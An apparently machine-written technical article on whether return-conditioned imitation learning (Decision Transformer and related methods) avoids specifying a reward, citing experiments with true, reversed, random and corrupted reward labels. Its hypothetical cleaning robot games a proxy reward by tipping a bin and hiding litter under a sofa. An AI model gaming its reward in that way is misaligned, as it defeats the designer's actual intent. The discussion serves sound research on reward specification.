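# Does return-conditioned imitation avoid the need to specify a reward?

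## How return conditioning works and what it promises

Return-conditioned imitation, or return conditioning, trains a model to act by using recordings of past behaviour, each labelled with the score that the behaviour earned. The model learns to predict the next action in each situation, given the score that followed. Its user then requests behaviour with a high score. Researchers developed the method for games, robots and other tasks that require many actions in a row.

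Return conditioning falls between imitation, which copies what a demonstrator did, and reinforcement learning, which searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. It can beat the average demonstrator without that search. The question for value specification, the task of telling a system what counts as good, is whether a designer who uses return conditioning still has to say what is valuable and, if so, where.

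### Imitation and reward maximization

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. A designer collects trajectories, which are runs of behaviour stored as sequences of situations and actions, and trains a model to output the recorded action in each situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to match given answers, and it uses no score. It works well when the demonstrators are good.

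A model trained by plain imitation copies its demonstrators' faults along with their skills, because it learns the behaviour policy, the whole mix of human or machine habits that produced the recordings. In *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) attribute this weakness to the lack of scores. Without scores, imitation has little means of telling good trajectories from bad ones, so the result mirrors the distribution of the training data. For example, if nine in ten recorded drivers brake late, the model will brake late about nine times in ten.

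Reinforcement learning does not need a demonstrator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation for robots, in which a reward function gives a number to every combination of a situation and an action. The learner looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected sum of rewards over time. Such a learner can surpass any human example. But the reward function has to include everything the designer cares about, and designers can usually write down only a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

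Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each piece of litter it drops in a bin. Tipping the bin over and collecting the same litter again earns more points than keeping the floor clean, so a robot that is good enough at maximizing points will tip the bin. A penalty for litter in view of the robot's camera removes that incentive but creates one to push litter under the sofa.

### The method step by step

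Return conditioning keeps the training procedure of behaviour cloning and adds one input, the return-to-go. This is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the trajectory. For example, if a recording of the cleaning robot lasts three steps and earns rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the return for the whole trajectory is 3, and the return-to-go is 3 at the first step, 2 at the second and 2 at the third. The recording supplies three training examples, each pairing a situation and its return-to-go with the action the robot took.

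A run that earned no reward also supplies training examples, all labelled 0, which show how to get a return of 0. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) bases its method on the observation that actions that led to mediocre returns are optimal supervision for a mediocre policy. The method can therefore use every recorded run, and none has to come from an expert.

Apart from details of notation, the training objective is

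$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{\tau \in D} \, \sum_{t} \, \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a_t \mid s_t, \hat R_t\right), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}$$

Here D is the set of recordings, τ is one trajectory, and s, a and r are the situation, action and reward at each step. Training adjusts the parameters θ of the model π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the situation and the return-to-go. Without the return-to-go, the formula is behaviour cloning. Training gives equal weight to reproducing behaviour that led to a return of 0 and behaviour that led to 100, so a preference for high returns enters only when somebody uses the model.

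In a very small world, a table of counts could replace the model. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with four states. From the starting state, one action earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only move costs 1. The other action earns 1 point and ends the run. A request for 2 points in one step selects the first action, as does a request for 1 point in two steps, since 2 minus 1 is 1. A request for 1 point in one step selects the second action. If several records matched a request, the table would give each action a probability equal to the share of those records that begin with it. Realistic tasks have far too many combinations of situation and score for a table, and most of them never occur in the recordings, so a neural network generalizes from those that do.

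To use the trained model, someone picks a target return. The model receives the current situation and the target, and outputs an action. The environment produces a reward and a new situation, the program subtracts the reward from the target, and the cycle repeats. If the user of the cleaning robot asks for 5 points and the first action earns 1, the target for the next action is 4. Srivastava and colleagues also count down the remaining time, so the full command has the form "so much reward in so many steps".

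### Where the idea came from and how well it works

Three papers introduced the idea in December 2019. Schmidhuber (2019) called it *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* because it takes the desired reward as an input and predicts actions, whereas conventional methods predict rewards from actions. He also hoped that a system trained on commands it had already fulfilled could extrapolate to earn more reward in less time. Srivastava and colleagues built the first working version. Their agents gathered their own data, kept the best trajectories so far, and then set their target return between the average of their top runs and one standard deviation above it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not formally maximize expected return, but it reached high returns on several tasks.

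Kumar and colleagues independently developed much the same algorithm and trained it on fixed recordings of a single half-trained policy. Conditioning on the return did about as well as behaviour cloning. Only a variant that conditioned on the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same situation, beat the average of the dataset.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made return conditioning widely known. Its model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that takes returns-to-go, situations and actions as one long sequence. In one test that shows the method's promise, an agent in a grid world must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third, and it earns a reward only if it arrives with the key. The training data consisted of 10,000 runs of random actions. Random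 behaviour succeeds 3.1% of the time, and behaviour cloning succeeded 1.6% of the time. The Decision Transformer, when conditioned on success, succeeded in 94.6% of runs, although its training data included no skilled demonstrations.

The transformer turned out to matter less than the conditioning. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) replaced the transformer with a plain network of two hidden layers and compared the methods on recordings of three simulated walking and running robots. In the scores below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

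| Source of the recordings | Behaviour cloning | Cloning the top 10% of runs | Decision Transformer | Two-layer network with return conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| One half-trained policy | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| Everything a policy did while learning | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| Half-trained policy and expert, mixed | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 100.0 |
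| Average | 39.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 54.7 |

Almost all of the gain over cloning comes from the two datasets that mix good and bad behaviour. Where a single policy of middling skill produced the data, the runs differed too little in return for conditioning to help much, and where the actions were random, return conditioning scored near the bottom of the scale. Cloning only the best tenth of the runs did about as well as either conditioned model. Emmons and colleagues examined one walking task more closely and concluded that their network was in effect imitating a subset of the demonstrations, although no one had filtered them beforehand.

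The gain is also unreliable. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks with human demonstrations, the same return-conditioned network scored 1.0, while behaviour cloning scored 51.5. Conditioning on a desired end state instead of a return raised the score to 54.0.

By 2026 textbooks presented the method as one standard option among several. Gammelli and colleagues treat conditioning on outcomes, along with filtering and weighting the data, as an extension of behaviour cloning. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, places the Decision Transformer in the same family as the simpler networks and warns that it may underperform when the data contain no high-return behaviour. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, also credits the conditioning, not the transformer, with making the method work.

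Rawat's own simulation of a shop that prices perishable stock qualifies the grid-world result. The recorded pricing was already close to optimal, so the score labels added almost nothing. The two-layer approach reached 97.0% of the best possible return, behaviour cloning 96.8% and the Decision Transformer 96.3%. New variants still appear, including *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) and *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026).

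### Three meanings of "an explicitly specified reward"

Whether return conditioning avoids the need to specify a reward depends on whether "specifying a reward" means providing a reward function, a set of reward labels or a target return.

A reward function is a rule that scores every possible behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has recorded. For the cleaning robot, it would assign a number to tipping the bin over even if no robot had ever done so. A system that learns by trial and error needs something like this because it may try anything, and every attempt needs a score. Return conditioning trains on a fixed set of recordings, so it doesn't need scores for unrecorded actions. Emmons and colleagues distinguish knowing how a reward function is defined from only receiving samples of it. They needed the definition to steer a simulated robot through a maze by naming the goal location,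 but only the samples to condition on returns. In this sense, the claim is that a designer can get better-than-average behaviour without writing a rule that scores all possible behaviour. Other methods that learn from fixed recordings also work from samples, so a defence of return conditioning in particular has to show some further advantage over them.

Reward labels are scores, grades or comments attached to past behaviour. A supervisor who watches 500 recorded shifts of the cleaning robot and marks each from 0 to 10 produces labels without writing a reward function. The labels can also be sparse. When Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the last step of each run, so that each trajectory carried a single total, scores on three datasets for a simulated hopping robot fell only slightly, from 107.6 to 107.3, from 67.6 to 60.7 and from 82.7 to 78.5. The claim is that judging past behaviour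 is much easier than foreseeing and evaluating everything that might happen, perhaps easy enough that it should not count as value specification. A sceptic will answer that the labels are the specification, written out case by case, and that any supervisor who counts only the litter in the log will give the bin-tipping robot a high mark.

A target return is the amount of return a user requests when running the model. It does not define what that return measures. Wang and colleagues note that users set the target by hand, often at the highest return in the dataset. Emmons and colleagues tuned it separately for each task, with values from 40 to 110, and found that the choice could matter a good deal. On one walking task, a request for 100 produced a return of about 70, while a request for 110 produced about 105. The claim in this sense is that requesting a level of performance commits the designer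 to less than an instruction to maximize does. A user can request a score that demonstrators are known to have reached by acceptable means, rather than the highest score that any behaviour could attain.

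## Where reward information enters the method

Return conditioning may still require people to specify what they value, but in the labels rather than in a reward function. The argument for this view is a short derivation that traces every difference between a return-conditioned model and a plain imitator to the labels and the requested return.

### What the labels contribute

During training, the model learns how often each action occurred among recordings that share a situation and a return-to-go. Write β(a|s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation s, and P(R|s,a) for the probability that the return R followed when it did. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what a request for R produces, given unlimited data and a flexible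 enough model:

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}, \qquad P(R \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \beta(a' \mid s)\,P(R \mid s, a')$$

The factor β(a|s) is plain imitation. The fraction is how often R followed this action divided by how often R followed in that situation overall. If R followed the action twice as often as it did overall, the model takes the action twice as often as the demonstrators did. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula and describes it as reweighting the behaviour policy towards actions that led to the requested return.

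Reward information appears only in the fraction. If the labels are unrelated to the behaviour, R is equally likely after every action, the fraction equals 1, and the result is behaviour cloning. If someone instead reverses the labels on a scale from 0 to 10, replacing each return R with 10 − R, a request for 10 matches the recordings that actually earned 0. The model then reproduces the worst recorded behaviour as faithfully as it would have reproduced the best.

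Nothing in the formula marks a high number as good. The labels could be colours, and a request for "blue" would work the same way. The people who attach the labels and choose the request decide which labels stand for good behaviour, and their choices have to match. A user who knew the labels were reversed could request 0 and get the best recorded behaviour.

### One set of recordings, opposite improvements

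Suppose a company has recorded 100 deliveries to the same address. The driver took the main road in 60 of them, a shortcut across some lawns in 25, and a detour around a school in 15. A model that clones the recordings will choose the routes in those proportions.

One manager cares about speed and marks every delivery that took less than ten minutes. These are 12 of the road deliveries, 24 of the shortcuts and none of the detours, or 36 in all. If the company requests a fast delivery, the probability of the shortcut is 0.25 × 0.96 / 0.36, or 67%.

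Another manager has a list of neighbours' complaints and marks the deliveries that drew none. None of the shortcut deliveries qualify. All 15 detours do, but only 10 of the 60 main-road deliveries do, because the main road passes the school gate. If the company requests a delivery without complaints, the model takes the detour with probability 0.15 × 1 / 0.25, or 60%, and never takes the shortcut.

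| Labels on the 100 deliveries | Road | Shortcut across lawns | Detour around the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Speed | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Speed, reversed | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| No complaints | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Speed, shuffled at random | about 60% | about 25% | about 15% |

The shuffled labels reproduce the original mix because about 36% of the deliveries by each route are now marked. Every row uses the same recordings, so the recordings cannot determine which row is an improvement.

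An observer cannot infer what the drivers valued from their choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person plans. For example, a driver who wants quiet streets and plans well makes the same choices as one who wants noisy streets but always picks the worst route for finding them. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because the explanation with the opposite reward is about as simple. Choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

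One such assumption, often reasonable, is that people mostly do what is best. In the delivery example it favours the main road, as plain imitation already does, and the company can't use it to decide whether to move towards the shortcut or the detour. The demonstrations do limit the outcome, since no labelling of these 100 deliveries could make the formula produce a route that no driver took. Experiments with deliberately wrong labels measure how much the demonstrations contribute in practice.

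Chen and colleagues recognize in their conclusion that their method depends on reward. They warn that malicious reward design could produce unintended behaviour, because their model acts on the return someone requests.

### Training labels, targets and rewards during use

Reward information can enter a working system through the training labels, the target return, and the rewards the system observes while it runs. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn system that uses all three. The system is a Decision Transformer that decides whether to send a user a push notification, show a badge on the app's icon, or do nothing.

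The training labels include several measures. Existing models predict how likely the user is to click, logs show whether the user visited the site, and a penalty discourages sending too many notifications. The engineers chose each measure as a stand-in for the general value of a good notification, which no one specified directly. They kept the scores separate rather than adding them with fixed weights, so whoever sets the targets decides the trade-off between clicks and fatigue. Ocejo and colleagues see this as an advantage because the company can adjust each target as its priorities change. The system increased user sessions by 0.72% compared with an earlier agent that used value estimates.

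Choosing a target requires some knowledge of which returns are attainable. If no recording from a situation earned the requested return, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both 0, and the formula defines no policy. A neural network will still output an action, but it has to extrapolate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore assume in their guarantees that the data contain the requested return and that the user knows the right value to request. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a low target may lead the agent to imitate mediocre trajectories, while a high one may take the model outside its data.

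In practice, users often choose the target less carefully. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), they generally set the initial target above the theoretical maximum to push the model towards high rewards. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues found that their model sometimes extrapolated successfully when they requested more than the best recorded return.

A program can also pick the target. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model on recordings of 41 Atari games, for which a single hand-picked number would make little sense. Their model predicts how likely each return is from the current situation, and the program then draws a target with log-probability proportional, up to a constant, to

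$$\log P(R \mid \text{history}) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}, \qquad \kappa = 10$$

The first term keeps the target plausible and the second favours high returns. The resulting agent reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the recordings. No user had to specify a target return, but the predictions still depended on the return labels, and the designers set the preference for high returns by choosing a positive κ. A negative κ would have made the same model favour low scores.

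Ocejo and colleagues also let their model predict the range of likely returns. The operator requests a quantile, such as a return near the top of that range, and doesn't need to know what numerical return to ask for.

The standard procedure subtracts each reward observed during use from the target, so each reward must be measured before the next decision. At LinkedIn, a click may come after that decision is due, so the model instead predicts a new return-to-go from the history at every step. Measurement errors also affect behaviour. If the cleaning robot's sensor counts each piece of litter twice, the remaining target falls too fast, and the robot aims too low for the rest of its shift. A designer can avoid the need to measure rewards during a run by giving all the reward at the end, since there is then nothing to subtract along the way.

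### How much less the designer has to supply

The delivery company needs only 100 yes-or-no marks and never has to decide how to score a drone delivery. Other methods that learn from fixed recordings share this advantage.

A more distinctive advantage of return conditioning is that it doesn't need information about which step earned the reward. The main evidence is the test in which Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the last step. They ran the same test on conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method for learning from fixed recordings. CQL learns a value function, which estimates the return to expect after each action. It adjusts each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next step, and it keeps estimates low for actions not in the recordings. The scores below are for the simulated hopping robot, and 100 is expert behaviour.

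| Source of the recordings | Decision Transformer, reward at every step | Decision Transformer, reward at the end | CQL, reward at every step | CQL, reward at the end | Cloning only the best trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy and expert, mixed | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 | 102.6 |
| One half-trained policy | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 | 65.9 |
| Everything a policy did while learning | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 | 70.6 |

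The likely reason is that CQL has to pass the final reward back through its estimates for all the earlier steps (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023, *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*). The Decision Transformer has the return-to-go at every step from the start, so a grader can give a whole run a single mark without working out which actions deserved it.

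Later results support the direction of this finding but not the near-total failure of CQL. Bhargava and colleagues ran the comparison on nine datasets from three robots. Delaying the rewards lowered CQL's average score from 83.64 to 40.78, but the Decision Transformer's only from 77.51 to 76.6. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) used the same settings in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* and reported separate results for the hopping robot. With delayed rewards, CQL scored 42.44 on the mixed recordings, 73.89 on recordings of the half-trained policy and 83.10 on recordings of a policy as it learned. On that last dataset, the Decision Transformer scored 71.59, and Chen and colleagues had measured only 2.0 for CQL.

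The test may also be unfair to CQL. Value-based methods like CQL assume that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. When all the reward is given at the last step, it depends on the entire run, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may violate this assumption.

Cloning only the best trajectories is an even simpler way to use the labels. It requires the returns to identify those trajectories, although Chen and colleagues list this baseline as reward-agnostic. In the tests by Omori and colleagues, cloning the top tenth of runs beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine delayed-reward datasets and averaged 78.22 against 75.39. Their explanation is that when the reward comes only at the end, the label serves only to identify good trajectories for the Decision Transformer.

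The key-and-door grid world fits this explanation. Return conditioning trained on random runs reached a success rate of 94.6%, and cloning only the successful runs reached 95.1%. Both methods used the same information, a record of which random runs had reached the door with the key.

Conditioning has an advantage over filtering when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of another agent's recorded Atari play. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, cloning everything scored 138.9, and cloning the top tenth scored 28.5. Filtering discards most of the recordings, including poor ones that conditioning can still use to learn how the game works. This gain comes from using the behaviour better, and the labels are still the only source of information about which behaviour is better.

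Labels can also be very coarse. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained language models to suggest replies in customer-service conversations. Their method sorts the returns into bins, and the user requests only the top bin. Their experiments used just two labels, 1 for a reply close enough in meaning to what the human had said and 0 for any other. Methods that used these labels, including return conditioning, improved the average reward by 1.5% to 5% over ordinary training. But even a yes-or-no label involves a judgement about value. Sodhi and colleagues used an automatic measure of similarity and set its cut-off at 0.6 because replies above that level seemed to them close enough in meaning.

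The effect of coarse reward labels depends on the recordings. Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced the rewards of a simulated four-legged robot with a 1 for runs in the top quarter and a 0 for the rest. On mixed recordings of a half-trained policy and an expert, the Decision Transformer scored 90.24 with full rewards and 120.6 with the coarse labels. Half of those recordings come from the expert, so the top quarter probably consists almost entirely of expert runs. On recordings that included the training process of a half-trained policy, the score fell from 88.07 to 66.3. With the same coarse labels, CQL scored 103.38 on the mixed recordings and slightly beat the Decision Transformer on the other three datasets.

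### Pretraining without rewards

*Future-conditioned Unsupervised Pretraining for Decision Transformer* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) removes reward labels from the main stage of training. It replaces the return with a learned summary of the next stretch of the trajectory. One network compresses that stretch into a short list of numbers, and the model learns to predict the current action from the past and this summary. Another network learns which summaries are likely from each situation. At run time, the system samples a likely summary and the model predicts an action from it. Trained on the delivery recordings, such a model could learn that some routes cross the lawns and others go around the school, but it would not rank them.

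Xie and colleagues tested the model before it had seen any reward, using eight datasets from four simulated robots. Its scores totaled 386.96, compared with 315.33 for the average recordings and 553.53 for a similar model trained with return labels. The gap between the two models was widest on recordings of a walking robot that was still learning, where the reward-free model scored 15.64, the model trained with labels 73.27 and the average recording 14.84.

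The reward-free model did clearly exceed the average on some datasets. On the data recorded while the hopping robot was learning, for example, it scored 28.56 against an average of 14.98. One possible reason is that training samples long recordings more often, and a robot that stays upright produces longer recordings and earns more reward. If so, the sampling rule unintentionally introduced a little information about quality.

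Reward returns in the second stage, called fine-tuning. The robot acts for another 200,000 steps and receives rewards, and a new network learns to predict the return of each summarized future. The system then draws a batch of likely futures and acts on the one with the highest predicted return. Xie and colleagues justify this with Bayes' rule, writing z for the summary of a future:

$$p(z \mid R, s) \;\propto\; p(z \mid s)\, p(R \mid z, s)$$

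This is the earlier formula with futures in place of actions, and its two factors again come from habit and reward. After fine-tuning, the total rose to 518.93, slightly above the 510.65 of the fine-tuned model that had used labels from the start.

Postponing the reward is useful because it leaves the choice of goal open. When Xie and colleagues changed the reward during fine-tuning so that a running robot had to jump instead, the model pretrained without rewards scored 70.39, while the one pretrained with the old reward labels scored −31.00. The totals over four altered tasks were 268.21 for pretraining without rewards and 101.45 for pretraining with them. One pretrained model can therefore be used with several definitions of good behaviour, but someone has to supply a definition before the model can do much more than imitate.

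The newer *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) follows the same plan. It pretrains a model to predict a summary of the future from the past alone, without rewards. To adapt the model to a new task, the method lets it act, selects the new trajectories with high returns, and trains critics, networks that estimate the value of each action. It then adjusts the model so that its actions get higher estimates from the critics. On tasks whose rewards were not used in pretraining, the full system averaged 87.3, compared with 80.4 for a version without guidance from the critics and 66.6 for an ordinary return-conditioned Decision Transformer.

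In both systems, the second stage requires more from the designer than labelling a fixed set of recordings, because the model produces new trajectories and each one needs a score. The designer must therefore have a reward function, or a grader who can score trajectories as fast as the model produces them. Adjusting the model to raise the critics' estimates also explicitly maximizes a learned score, a step that return conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary.

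## How much the demonstrations specify without correct labels

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels show that a return-conditioned model's improvement on its demonstrators does not depend entirely on the reward labels. By Bayes' rule, a model with reversed labels should reproduce the worst recorded behaviour, and one with meaningless labels should merely imitate the demonstrators. In the largest set of tests, however, a Decision Transformer with reversed labels kept about nine-tenths of its lead over the average recording.

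### Training on wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents on fixed recordings. They used 15 datasets of simulated walking and running robots from the D4RL benchmark, and recorded data on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each dataset, they trained agents on the true rewards and on three wrong versions. One gave 0 at every step, another gave a random number between 0 and 1, and the third reversed the sign of every reward, so the best run had the lowest return.

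Li and colleagues compared five methods, and 1,200 of the agents trained with wrong or true rewards were Decision Transformers. For each one, they drew a target return from the top 10% of returns in the data, measured by the rewards the agent had trained on. When those rewards were reversed, the target return therefore matched the worst 10% of the runs. The scores below again run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for expert behaviour.

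| Robot and source of the recordings | Average recording | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer, true rewards | All zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Hopper, policy while learning | 15.0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
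| Walker, half-trained policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| Walker, policy while learning | 14.8 | 19.3 | 56.3 | 53.9 | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Walker, half-trained and expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 108.5 | 108.4 | 108.5 | 108.4 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 40.7 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| HalfCheetah, policy while learning | 27.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 37.1 | 37.0 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |
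| Average | 46.2 | 52.2 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 | 69.0 |

The Decision Transformer scored 24.7 points above the average recording with true rewards and still 22.8 points above it with reversed rewards. It beat the average recording in every row, by 2 to 54 points.

Setting every return to 0 gives the cleanest test, because the label then carries no information and the model purely imitates, using the last 20 steps. This imitator scored 68.1 on average, while ordinary behaviour cloning, which sees only the current situation, scored 52.2. Most of the Decision Transformer's lead over cloning on these datasets therefore did not come from the labels.

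This complicates a comparison often used as evidence for conditioning. Rawat, for example, cites average scores of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 47.7 for behaviour cloning on nine D4RL datasets. The two methods differ in how much history they see as well as in their labels. Labels can produce a similar gain without history. The two-layer network of Emmons and colleagues sees only the current situation and the requested return, and it did nearly as well as the Decision Transformer. So the labels were enough to produce much of the gain, but they weren't necessary for it.

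Li and colleagues tuned the other four methods separately for each dataset and kind of reward, choosing the settings with the best true scores, so those methods received some correct reward information. They did not tune the Decision Transformer, so its results are a cleaner test of wrong labels. But without tuning, it may have made poor use of correct labels. On the three datasets that mix half-trained and expert behaviour, it averaged 92.4 with true rewards, while Emmons and colleagues reported 100.8.

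On the robot-arm tasks, the reward labels made almost no difference to the Decision Transformer's success rate. It succeeded in an average of 59% of runs with true rewards, 59% with zeros and 60% with reversed rewards. Plain imitation (behaviour cloning) did better, succeeding in 71%.

### Where the improvement came from

Part of the explanation is how people collect recordings. A run of the hopping robot ends when its body drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. The robot therefore stayed upright in the long recordings, which have higher returns. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. In the recordings of the half-trained hopper, a run's return is almost proportional to its length.

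Many methods that learn values from fixed recordings can exploit this bias because they are pessimistic, meaning they give low estimates to actions whose consequences the data do not cover. The data stop where the robot falls, so a pessimistic method avoids falling even if its rewards don't penalize a fall. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and illustrate it with a grid world that contains a key and some lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner found the key with zero, random or reversed rewards, but behaviour cloning did not.

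One such method, ATAC, scored 84.8 on recordings of the half-trained hopper with true rewards and 91.5 with reversed ones. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method will do nearly as well as possible if the rewards are correct. They prove the same for incorrect rewards if the data are so one-sided that any policy performs well as long as it pursues the given rewards and stays within the data.

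The proof does not cover the Decision Transformer, which does not use pessimism. Li and colleagues suggest that it may be insensitive to the reward labels because it does not explicitly maximize returns. It still kept the robots upright. In the recordings of the hopper as it learned, the average run lasted 197 steps. Under the Decision Transformer, runs lasted 935 steps with true rewards and 826 with reversed ones, even though the return requested with reversed rewards matched runs that had fallen almost at once.

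Two of the model's inputs could produce this result. The Decision Transformer receives the step number, and only robots that stayed upright reach step 500, so late in a run it has only their actions to imitate. It also sees the last 20 steps, which may show whether it has been moving like a skilled policy or a clumsy one, making it likely to continue in the same way.

The reversed request also quickly becomes meaningless. A hopper that falls early has a reversed return slightly below 0. If the robot stays up longer than that, each further step brings a negative reward, and subtracting it raises the target. The target soon becomes positive, and the formula defines no policy for a return that never occurs in the recordings.

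Random rewards can also carry information about how long a run lasted. If each step's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the return is about half the number of steps, so asking for a high return means asking for a long run. For the hopper and the walker, long runs are usually good ones. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the recordings all last 1,000 steps, so the random returns are all close to 500 and can't be used to tell good runs from bad ones.

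Even with wrong labels, the data still reflected some human judgement about good behaviour, because somebody had decided that a run ends when the robot falls. In the robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues themselves changed the simulator so that a run ended when the arm reached its goal. They note that the original version, where every run lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, generally has no such bias. A rule for when to stop recording is easier to write than a reward function, but it also gives the system information about what counts as success.

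### Protection from bad labels and loss of control

The HalfCheetah recordings have no length bias, so they show the effect of the labels more clearly. The mixed dataset contains runs with scores from 0 to nearly 100. The table compares the Decision Transformer with three methods that estimate values, including implicit Q-learning (IQL).

| Method | True rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|
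| IQL | 94.8 | 37.9 |
| ATAC | 91.5 | 41.0 |
| CQL | 75.2 | 42.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 78.8 | 78.3 |

IQL and ATAC came close to expert behaviour with correct reward labels and fell well below the recordings' average score of 64.4 with reversed ones. The Decision Transformer scored about the same in both cases, so the reversed labels did not hurt it, but it was 16 points behind IQL when the labels were correct. On recordings of a HalfCheetah that acted at random, CQL reached 30.7 with correct labels, while the Decision Transformer scored 2.3 with every set of labels.

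If a model behaves the same even when its labels are wrong, careless grading does little harm, but the designer also can't use the labels to specify what matters. For example, the cleaning company might relabel its recordings to penalize noise and find that the robot behaves exactly as before.

Researchers who work on the method treat this insensitivity as a defect. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) notes that the Decision Transformer cannot make its actual return match the target, and aims to minimize the gap. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target return. Fixing the defect would give users more control, but would presumably also make the model follow wrong labels more closely.

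Correct labels mattered most where the recorded behaviour was most varied. On recordings of the hopper while it was learning, the Decision Transformer scored 84.0 with true rewards and between 60.7 and 68.8 with wrong ones, a difference of 15 to 23 points. Li and colleagues explain that these recordings come from many policies and contain many ways of staying upright, some of them poor. Avoiding a fall is therefore not enough, and the method needs rewards to tell the good ways from the bad. They conclude that a more diverse dataset can hurt performance when good rewards are unavailable.

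Expert recordings are the other extreme. The expert hopper's runs averaged 108.5, and the Decision Transformer scored between 107.2 and 109.0 regardless of the labels. Imitating the runs was enough to produce good behaviour, with little left to improve.

### Rewards that are only partly wrong

Real labels are more likely to contain some errors than to be wrong throughout. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) corrupted 30% of the rewards in nine small datasets covering walking and running robots, kitchen tasks and a robot hand. In one test they replaced those rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, and in another they reversed their signs.

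| Method | 30% of rewards random | 30% of rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (uses no rewards) | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| CQL | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| RIQL, a version of IQL designed for corrupted data | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 50.9 | 54.7 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 63.5 | 61.5 |

The Decision Transformer stayed well ahead of behaviour cloning. Its lead over the value-based methods depended partly on the datasets being small. When trained on the full recordings of the three walking and running robots, with random errors in the rewards, RIQL averaged 60.4 and the Decision Transformer 52.3.

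The arithmetic of returns helps to explain why conditioning tolerates such errors. If a random 30% of the rewards in a long run change sign, the expected return becomes

$$0.7R - 0.3R = 0.4R$$

where R is the true return. The labels shrink, but better runs still tend to have higher ones, so a request for a high return still selects them. Replacing 30% of the rewards with random numbers that average 0 has a similar effect, with 0.7R in place of 0.4R and more noise.

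Systematic errors do not cancel in this way. If a supervisor credits the bin-tipping robot for every piece of litter, adding up more rewards only increases the error.

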